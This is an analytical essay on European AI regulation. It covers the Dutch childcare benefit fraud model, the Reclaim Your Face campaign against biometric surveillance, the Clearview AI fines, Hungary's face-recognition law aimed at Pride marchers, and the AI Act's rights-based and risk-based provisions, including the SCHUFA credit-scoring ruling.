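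This argument is persuasive for the investigation of the Ghanaian applicants but weaker for the model, whose nationality indicator treated a German and a Ghanaian alike and counted a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent as Dutch. The model as a whole still had unequal effects. A government analysis in April 2022 found that an indicator based on the age of a person's citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect, and that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

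### Was it an algorithm scandal?

Amnesty's report calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the affair and lists many other causes, including harsh rules and ruthless debt collection. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), was worded less carefully. It described racial profiling in the design of the algorithm, then said that tens of thousands of parents had faced false accusations "as a result".

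The figures do not support this. Over its lifetime the model selected about 26,000 childcare claims and 67,000 housing-benefit claims, from more than 80,000 people. Of those people, Dienst Toeslagen reports, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. That is a small minority of all the victims, and the model need not have caused the trouble even in these cases. (The 26,000 claims are unrelated to the early estimate of 26,000 victims.)

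The department also compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked simply because the benefit was large.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reminder sent after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
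| Marked for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Entered in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The families whom the model selected fared no worse, except for the marks for future checks, which led to few new requests for documents. The last row excludes claims that the researchers picked because the parents were recognised victims. It suggests that contact with the department was dangerous for parents however they came to its attention.

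The findings call for caution because the department was studying itself, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. It sampled claims by outcome, so the proportions do not describe all claims. It also did not examine whether the model had picked the right people, which is the main question in a discrimination complaint. If a foreign parent was checked when a Dutch parent with the same file would not have been, the foreign parent was treated unequally, even if the official was polite and the benefit stayed the same. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

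The 2020 inquiry's report contains little about the model. Parliament had excluded risk profiles that used nationality from the inquiry because the data protection authority was already investigating them, so the limited coverage is only weak evidence that the model did not matter.

The all-or-nothing approach was the most important single cause of the large debts. Without it, the model would still have discriminated, but the couple in the example would have owed €275. Without the model, the department would still have had the CAF team, and it was already demanding large repayments in 2012, before the model existed. The "intent or gross negligence" label made the debts unpayable for many families, and the group investigations brought in people with no individual evidence against them.

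The courts could have stopped this, since the law did not directly require the all-or-nothing approach. For years the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, held that it did not have to test these repayment orders for proportionality, and the department took its rulings as permission to continue. The Council reversed its position on 23 October 2019, and in December the government introduced proportional repayment. The parents had needed the courts to weigh the repayment orders much earlier, in the way the judges in the SyRI case weighed that system a few months later.

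In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published on EDRi's website, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva called for a binding ban on using nationality and ethnicity data, or proxies for them, when authorities score people for possible fraud. They also called for effective remedies for people whose rights the authorities had violated. The ban would have made the checks fairer, but a court willing to test proportionality would have helped far more families.

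### Compensation and later cases

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and more if the financial loss was greater. Paying it has taken years, because officials must reconstruct old files and assess individual losses. In 2026 the Netherlands still had a junior minister, Sandra Palmen, for this task alone. As a legal adviser in the benefits department, she had written an internal memo in March 2017 recommending compensation for the CAF 11 parents, but the department's managers did not follow her advice.

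People the model selected can get compensation if they are victims of the wider scandal. In December 2024, the government had not yet decided whether they should also receive something for the use of the model itself. Dienst Toeslagen was watching how the student-finance agency, DUO, handled a similar question.

DUO had used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for those who live away from their parents. The profile used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. It contained no data on nationality or origin, but it still selected students with a migration background much more often than others. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, and later that year it promised to repay more than 10,000 students. The case shows why campaigners wanted a ban to cover proxies. It also shows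 how hard such a ban would be to apply, since distance from the parents' home is plainly relevant to whether a student has really moved out.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city left out nationality, tested for bias and consulted welfare recipients, who opposed the plan. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the revised model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the existing method at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

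National agencies are still pursuing such tools. The benefits department says it cannot check every application by hand, and in late 2024 it was piloting a new selection model for housing benefit, together with a human-rights impact assessment. The data protection regulator has taken up a question the SyRI judges left open, namely when selecting someone for a check counts as an automated decision. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that in August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. The regulator expects meaningful human review before a selection has serious consequences, and wants people to be able to find out about it. The childcare model would probably have failed on human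 review, because officials did not know why they were looking at a file. The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator sent it a reassessment of how it organises the protection of personal data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

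## The campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance

Dutch courts ruled on the welfare systems years after officials had started using them. European rights groups tried to act earlier on face recognition in public places. In November 2020 they launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for an EU-wide ban on what they called biometric mass surveillance. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as face shape or gait, that can identify them. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing such data with a database. The campaign called this mass surveillance if it covered everyone or if the targets were chosen arbitrarily.

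The campaign's official petition collected less than 8% of the signatures it needed. The AI Act nevertheless bans live face recognition by police, with exceptions. Hungary passed a law that tested the ban less than two months after it took effect.

### A petition that fell short

The campaign began with 12 groups and an online petition that had almost 14,000 signatures by January 2021, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). The groups then switched to a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official way for citizens to ask for a new law.

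The organisers of such an initiative first register their text with the Commission. They then have 12 months to collect a million signatures from EU citizens old enough to vote in European elections. In at least seven countries, they must also reach a minimum number that depends on how many seats the country has in the European Parliament. If national authorities verify enough signatures, the organisers present their case at a hearing in Parliament within three months, and the Commission must announce within six months what it will do and why, as Privacy International's *Ban biometric mass surveillance* explains. The Commission may decide to do nothing.

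The Commission registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi considered this a victory in itself, because many politicians and analysts had argued that the EU had no power to ban biometric surveillance. Registration did make that objection harder to sustain, but EDRi's reading is generous, since the Commission refuses registration only if a proposal is manifestly outside its powers.

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021, and the Commission extended the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. The final count was 78,092, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* More than 61,000 people had signed by October 2021, so relatively few signed in the last ten months. Germans provided almost 30,000 signatures.

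The coalition had little money. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* lists less than €47,000 in support up to August 2021, nearly all of it from EDRi. The coalition also refused on principle to buy targeted advertising on social media, which all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* The verification rules probably also discouraged people worried about surveillance from signing, since Germans had to give their full address and date of birth, and Italians and Spaniards an identity number.

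### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban has four premises, and police forces and governments have a reply to each.

The campaign's main premise, in the words of the initiative, is that scanning everyone is "inherently unnecessary and disproportionate". If that is right, there is no need to assess each camera separately, because none could pass a proportionality test.

The best-known judicial reply comes from outside the EU, in a 2020 ruling by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Ed Bridges had complained that South Wales Police used facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest, where the cameras had probably scanned his face. He won, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. But the judges, applying the European Convention on Human Rights, rejected his argument that the scanning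 was disproportionate. They considered the effect on him negligible because the software deleted his data almost immediately, and they did not accept that it became more serious because thousands of others had passed the same camera. The EDPB takes the opposite view. The court's reasoning is plausible for one van on one afternoon, but much less so for a permanent network, which would scan the same people every day and could be used to reconstruct their movements.

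The campaign also argued that face recognition deters people from protesting. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in the Glukhin case that it could. Campaigners cited a survey by the EU's rights agency, FRA, in which 83% of Europeans were against sharing their face data with authorities. The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and people who stay away from a demonstration are hard to count. Police forces reply that their watch lists contain wanted people and that peaceful demonstrators have nothing to fear. Whether that is true depends on whom the law lets them put on the lists.

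Campaigners also argued that the software misidentifies some groups more often than others. In *Reclaim Your Face*, AlgorithmWatch complained that authorities kept installing such systems despite mounting evidence that they were inaccurate. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups than for others, though the differences were much smaller for the most accurate algorithms. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by the police in London and found no significant difference by ethnicity or sex at the strictest settings, though there was one at looser settings. The police therefore have a fairly good answer to this objection, provided that they buy accurate software and keep the settings strict. Bias is a reason to regulate face recognition, but a weak reason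 to ban it permanently. Better software, if anything, strengthens the other objections, because more accurate cameras make it easier to track people.

The fourth premise is that safeguards fail in practice. According to the initiative's text, authorities had often installed biometric systems without first assessing whether they were necessary. EU data-protection law already restricts the use of biometric data, but its exceptions are broad, and national parliaments can add new ones. Governments reply that weak safeguards should be strengthened, for example by requiring a judge's permission for each use, and that a ban would prevent police from using biometric systems to search for an abducted child.

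The campaign's victories support arguments both for and against the need for a ban. The Italian data protection authority rejected a live face-recognition system that the police had bought, officials in Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would detect suspicious behaviour, and the Portuguese government withdrew a bill. Existing law and public pressure were enough in these cases. But each victory required local activists who had noticed the plan, and a later government could try again. The argument that cameras installed to find abducted children will eventually serve other purposes was still a prediction in 2021, but later events in Hungary supported it.

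### The Clearview AI fines

The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking anyone, and sold police forces a tool to search them. With no ban in place, several groups from the campaign, including Privacy International and the Greek organisation Homo Digitalis, complained to data protection authorities in five countries in May 2021.

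In March 2022 the Italian authority fined Clearview €20 million, ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy and banned further collection. The Greek authority fined it the same amount in July, after a complaint on behalf of Marina Zacharopoulou, a member of Homo Digitalis. France fined it €20 million later that year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The regulators answer that the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe.

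The regulators have the better legal argument, but they have struggled to enforce their decisions against Clearview, which has no European assets to seize. When the company did not comply with the French order, the French regulator added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The AI Act now bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. This makes the rule clearer but does not solve the problem of enforcing it against a company in New York.

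### From the first draft to the December 2023 deal

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act would have banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with wide exceptions. The draft did not ban the same technique on recorded footage.

Two months later, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the draft. They asked for a ban on automated recognition of people in public places, by anyone and for any purpose, covering faces, gait, voices and typing patterns. They also argued that whether footage is live or recorded is a poor guide to how intrusive identification is. They warned that identifying people after a political protest could deter others from protesting just as much as identifying them during it. The opinion did not bind lawmakers, but Europe's data-protection regulators now supported the campaigners' central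 demand.

In October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on police use of AI by 377 votes to 248. Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* reports that MEPs called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and on police use of private databases such as Clearview's. They were more cautious about face recognition in general, asking for its suspension until police could prove that it respected fundamental rights. Some members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried unsuccessfully to weaken the text. The resolution was not binding, but the same Parliament would have to vote on the AI Act.

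Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The EPP again proposed exceptions, including for missing people and terrorist attacks, but Parliament rejected them. Parliament entered the negotiations with a complete ban on live identification, while the national governments in the Council insisted on exceptions for the police. After about three days of talks, the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament gave up the complete ban in return for tighter conditions on the exceptions.

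| Issue | Commission draft, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use live identification in public | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exceptions for finding suspects | 32 categories of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 categories, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Other exceptions | Crime victims, missing children, threats to life, terrorism | None | Crime victims, missing people of any age, threats to life, terrorism |
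| Recorded footage | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, unless a judge approves a search linked to a serious crime | Allowed as high-risk, with approval required for many searches |
| Untargeted collection of face images | Not banned | Banned | Banned |

The final text is stricter than the Commission's draft on most points but much closer to it than to Parliament's position.

### How the petition influenced the law

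Reclaim Your Face claims much of the credit for these votes, and quotes an unnamed insider at an EU advisory body who called the initiative the "most politically powerful ECI ever". But the idea of a ban was older than the campaign. In a draft leaked in January 2020, the Commission had considered prohibiting face recognition in public places for three to five years, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had called for a halt before the initiative began. The campaign also redefined its goal afterwards. In January 2021 EDRi treated the million signatures as a serious target, but the campaign later wrote that it had used the initiative "to get as much attention as possible".

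The petition could still matter despite failing. If it had succeeded, Parliament would have held a hearing and the Commission would have replied to the request for a law. But the Commission was already drafting a law, and Parliament was about to spend three years on it, so the organisers could do without the formal procedure if they could persuade the people negotiating the text.

The initiative gave campaigners a single demand before the draft AI Act appeared, and a reason to recruit allies. By the end, 76 organisations from 20 countries had joined, including football supporters, a trade union federation and Roma and Sinti groups. Campaigners met the MEPs in charge of the Act and sent an open letter from 53 organisations. In May 2022 both lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, announced their support for a ban. The joint opinion probably influenced Parliament as much as the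 campaign did, since it let MEPs support a ban without appearing to follow activists.

The campaign had less success with governments. Germany's coalition parties promised in their November 2021 agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public places, but the Council as a whole still demanded exceptions. Interior ministers had little reason to fear the campaign's petition, because fewer than one in 5,000 EU citizens had signed it.

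### What Article 5 bans and permits

The biometric rules in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. They bar police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to search for suspects in crimes listed in the Act, which include murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not theft or vandalism.

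Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and each country may set stricter limits or allow no use at all. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding, and the authorisation must limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency they can start without it but must apply within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete all data and results. Police must also notify the data protection authority, and nobody may take a decision that harms a person solely because the software found a match.

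A camera permanently mounted at a railway station to look for 200 wanted people would therefore probably be illegal. Two weeks of scanning for a few named murder suspects, with a judge's permission, would probably be legal in a country that had passed the necessary law.

EDRi warned that the wide exceptions might legitimise the technology. The fear is reasonable, because a government that wants to use the exceptions now has a template for doing so lawfully. But without the Act, police could try to rely on vaguer national laws, as they had before. The Act's national security exemption is another weak point, because governments have considerable freedom to decide what it covers.

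The largest gap in the ban concerns recorded footage. If police film a crowd and later compare the faces with a database, the Act treats the system as high-risk instead of banning it. Under Article 26, police need approval from a judicial or administrative authority no later than 48 hours after starting such a search, except when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The Act does not limit these searches to a list of serious crimes. The rules for high-risk systems also did not yet apply in 2025.

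Much therefore depends on what counts as live. The Act defines live identification to include "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that the ban does not cover a search made after the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. By that standard, the Moscow police who identified Glukhin from pictures on Telegram would not have broken Article 5, at least until they looked for him on the underground.

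### Hungary's law against Pride marchers

Hungary already let police use face recognition for petty offences that could lead to detention. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, parliament extended this to all petty offences, including jaywalking, on 18 March 2025. The same law let police ban events that depict or promote homosexuality or gender change to people under 18, and Viktor Orbán's government described the annual Budapest Pride march as such an event. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The authorities could collect the fine like a tax, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) told the UN that people had no effective remedy against this. The governing majority had introduced and passed the bill in one day.

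Benifei told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be "the first big test" of the AI Act. If police identified marchers live, he was right. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not among the exceptions, and attending a parade is not comparable to the crimes on the list.

The Commission was more guarded. A spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Police could film the march, match the faces days later and then post the fines. Article 5 would probably not cover this, although the threat to the marchers would be the same. The regulators had warned about this in 2021.

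Rights groups disputed that Hungary could use this route. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three organisations argued that the Hungarian law did introduce live identification. Hungary had another possible defence, since the Act defines law enforcement mainly in terms of criminal offences and Hungarian law treats attending a banned march as an infraction. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* rejects this defence too. It would be odd if a government could escape the ban by using face recognition for offences too minor to count as crimes. Even if Article 5 did not apply, Hungary would have difficulty with other European law. EU rules on police data allow biometric processing only where strictly necessary, and the Glukhin judgment would also count against Hungary.

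No court has settled these questions. The groups asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure, in which it can take a member state to the Court of Justice, and to request interim measures while the case was pending. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, noted in 2025 that the Commission had not replied. TrueQueer, an LGBTQ news site, later quoted the Commission as saying it was "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities". The Commission appears never to have opened a case under the AI Act.

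The march took place in June 2025 anyway, after the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event. Police banned it, but hundreds of thousands of people came, more than ever before, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary*. The authorities then said they would not fine participants, but they opened a criminal investigation against the mayor. The turnout is some evidence against the claim that face recognition deters protest, though nobody knows how many people stayed at home. Those who came may have felt safe in such a large crowd, or come because of the ban. A smaller march in a provincial town would offer less protection and publicity.

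An election and an older court case changed the situation in Hungary. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026. On 21 April the Court of Justice ruled, in a case the Commission had started in 2021, that the "child protection" law on which the Pride ban rested violated EU law. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* lists the grounds, which include several Charter rights, the GDPR and, for the first time as a separate violation, the EU's founding values. The judgment did not concern face recognition. Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and the organiser of a banned march in Pécs because of the judgment.

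Police did not ban Budapest Pride in June 2026, but the law that had allowed them to do so was still in force, and face recognition could still be used for any petty offence. In HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), six Hungarian organisations asked the new government to restore the earlier face-recognition rules, then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. This was much less than the ban Reclaim Your Face had wanted.

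On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports. Human-rights advocates welcomed the vote but called for a review of other discriminatory provisions, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The reform weakens the basis for banning Pride, because the assembly law refers to the clause that parliament replaced. The face-recognition power does not depend on that clause, so police can still use it to identify people for offences as minor as jaywalking unless parliament repeals it separately.

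## Rights-based and risk-based regulation in the making of the AI Act

Rights groups objected to the design of the whole AI Act, not only to the few paragraphs on face recognition. They wanted a law that gave people enforceable rights, as data-protection law does, but the Commission proposed one that sorted AI systems by risk. The groups lost that argument early and spent the next three years trying to add such rights to the Commission's text.

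### Two models of regulation

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses or products that the lawmaker judges more dangerous, based on how likely and how severe the harm is. Low-risk uses face few duties or none. Rights-based regulation starts from entitlements and remedies that every affected person holds, whatever the risk category. For example, a shop must tell a customer what data it holds about her even if the data could hardly harm anyone.

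In February 2021, two months before the Commission published its draft, Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* argued for rights-based regulation, with the GDPR as its example. Many in industry call the GDPR risk-based because some of its duties, such as those after a data breach, depend on risk. Access Now responded by citing an older statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights apply "regardless of the level of the risks". It wanted anyone developing or using an AI system, in any sector, to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate rights. It also argued that the law should ban a few uses that violate rights so fundamentally that no safeguard can help.

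Neither the rights-based nor the risk-based model exists in a pure form, since the GDPR includes some risk assessment and the AI Act includes some rights. The difference matters most to people who believe they were treated unfairly because of a computer system and want to challenge it.

### A refused loan under the GDPR

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

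Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was the Court of Justice of the European Union's first ruling on this article. The Court found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score, so the decision was solely automated. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score is too low.

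If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information, OQ would have had no way to find out how her score was calculated. The bank would have owed her an explanation but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The judges avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it.

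Such scoring is therefore illegal unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human review, give her own view, contest the result and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

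*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which the Court of Justice ruled on the trade-secret defence in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her score was good. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person concerned may see.

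These rights are strong but slow to enforce. OQ complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Luxembourg judgment came three and a half years later.

### The same loan under the AI Act

The AI Act protects the same applicant mainly by requiring others to act before she applies. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, though not those that detect financial fraud. The company that builds such a system, which the Act calls the provider, has to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses it, the deployer, has fewer duties. If everyone does this well, the applicant gets a fair score without needing a lawyer.

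If the score is unfair anyway, the Act lets her complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that also takes unsafe products off the shelves. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work but need not respond to hers, according to *Packed with Loopholes*, an analysis by three civil-liberties organisations (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024). She can also ask the deployer to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, which it must do under Article 86 (European Commission, *Article 86*). The Act does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision, so she needs the GDPR for that.

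In one respect Article 86 covers more people than the GDPR, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output. If a bank employee weighed an applicant's score alongside other facts, the applicant might fail under Article 22 of the GDPR but still get an explanation under the AI Act. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the same right, so it adds little in a case like OQ's.

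Article 86 may also reopen the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed. The Commission's draft guidance, on its *Essential Services* page, treats a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk even if a different company uses the score. But the duty to explain falls on a deployer that has taken a decision, and here the agency runs the system while the bank refuses the loan. A court could again treat the score as the decision, but the text contains no such rule. In January 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC asked the EU for guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and link them to redress (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

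The question is still theoretical, because the high-risk rules for credit scoring do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the annotated text of *Article 6*.

### Why the Commission chose product-safety law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and they give it no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does allow it to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. The GDPR was based on a separate treaty article about data protection. The Commission used that article for parts of the AI Act, mainly the limits on police biometrics, and based the rest on Article 114.

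It also had an existing model in EU product-safety law. For decades the EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in roughly the same way, under what it now calls the New Legislative Framework. The law sets the main safety requirements, including exact limits for some hazards such as toxic metals. Standards bodies then work out the technical details, such as how hard to pull on a teddy bear's eye when testing whether it comes off. A manufacturer that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. It usually checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and inspectors may test the product later. Companies and officials knew this system, and it seemed likely to avoid the slow enforcement that had disappointed many people under the GDPR. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act kept its product-safety basis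 throughout the negotiations, while references to fundamental rights partly replaced earlier ones to ethical principles.

The choice places most duties on the provider. This is sensible for a toy, whose dangers lie mostly in its design, but less so for software that a public office uses to make decisions. The provider of a model like the one in the Dutch childcare case could have removed the nationality indicator, but it could not have stopped officials from demanding a whole year's benefit back over a small underpayment.

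The AI Act also leaves much of its content to technical standards. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out that product rules normally rest on measurable limits, and that the AI Act has almost none. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men, the Act does not say whether the difference is acceptable. A standards committee may in effect decide, although the question is as much political as technical.

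Finally, product-safety law gives the people at risk few claims of their own. It has never needed many, because parents whose child is hurt by a faulty toy can sue under liability law. But someone who loses a job or a loan because of biased software usually has no such injury. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

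Some lawyers take a more favourable view of the EU's power to legislate for the internal market. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, argues that the EU now uses this power to build a regulated market with public interests, including rights, written into the rules. The AI Act's bans support this reading, since they are plainly not meant to promote software sales.

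### The civil society statement of November 2021

Once the draft was out, rights groups mostly chose to amend it rather than fight its design. In August 2021 Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* called the proposal "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. This was a clear retreat from the group's position in February, though probably a realistic one, since Parliament and the Council were not going to start again.

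The groups published their joint demands on 30 November 2021 in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, drafted the statement. It lists 114 signatories, while AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) mentions EDRi and 119 others. The signatories included migrant, disability, anti-racism and trade-union organisations, as well as the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extreme risks from AI.

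The statement calls the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because a system's danger depends on where it is used, which nobody can fully know in advance. It does not ask the EU to abolish the risk tiers, and its first demand is that the EU be able to update all of them. Under the draft, the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list only within eight fixed headings, and it could not add to the bans.

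The groups' second demand was to ban more than biometric systems. They wanted to prohibit emotion recognition, software said to detect people's character or beliefs from their bodies, predictive policing, and risk profiling of migrants. They also wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities, and they objected that the draft banned manipulative systems only if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

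The next two demands are that organisations using AI assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and publish the results, and that they enter each use in a public EU database. The draft required only providers to register, so a citizen could have learned that a company sold welfare-fraud software but not that her own city had bought it. Affected people should also receive notice that a high-risk system is in use.

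The fifth demand comes closest to the rights-based model. It would give people two rights they could enforce in court: a right not to be subject to a system that breaks the Act, and a right to a clear explanation of decisions made with the help of AI. It would also let public-interest organisations file complaints that trigger an investigation, which would have helped in a case like SyRI, where hardly anyone could show that the system had processed their data.

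The sixth and seventh demands are that all AI systems, whatever their risk, be accessible to people with disabilities and have their energy use disclosed. The eighth would confine standards to technical questions and give civil society a real part in writing them. The last includes ending the exemption for large EU databases, applying the same rules to systems that European companies export, and giving regulators more staff. The Commission had planned for 1 to 25 full-time posts per country.

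### What Parliament adopted and what became law

Parliament accepted much of this in its negotiating position of June 2023. When its committees approved the text that spring, Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* called it "brave and bold". Pop, in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*, also thought it a significant improvement on the Commission's draft. The final Act kept less of it, and *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition's joint analysis, details the losses.

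| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the high-risk list | Commission may add uses and whole new areas | Commission may add uses only within the eight existing areas |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work, in education, for police and at borders | Banned at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Banned if based on profiling, location or past offences | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
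| Risk profiling of migrants | High-risk, not banned | High-risk, not banned |
| Rights impact assessments | Nearly all users of high-risk systems | Mainly public services, lenders and some insurers |
| Registering use in the EU database | Public bodies and the largest platforms | Public bodies, but police and migration authorities only in a closed section |
| Complaints | Right to complain, and to sue an authority that ignores the complaint | Right to complain |
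| Explanation of decisions | Yes | Yes, unless other EU law already provides it |
| Accessibility | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |
| Provider says its system is not high-risk | Must notify the regulator, which has three months to object | Decides for itself, records the reasons and registers the system |
| National security | No exemption beyond military systems | Exempt |

Parliament's concessions mostly concerned police, borders and security, where national governments in the Council wanted freedom to act. The protections it secured mainly bind companies and civilian agencies. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) traces how protection rose and fell as the text passed between the institutions.

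The coalition criticised the final Act for not letting public-interest organisations file complaints. This may have been too pessimistic, because Article 85 allows "any natural or legal person" to file one, which seems to include an organisation acting in its own name. Day and colleagues explain, however, that organisations can represent affected people only where consumer rights are involved, so a group could act for borrowers with unfair credit scores but not for protesters whom police had identified using facial recognition.

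### Are risk tiers compatible with rights?

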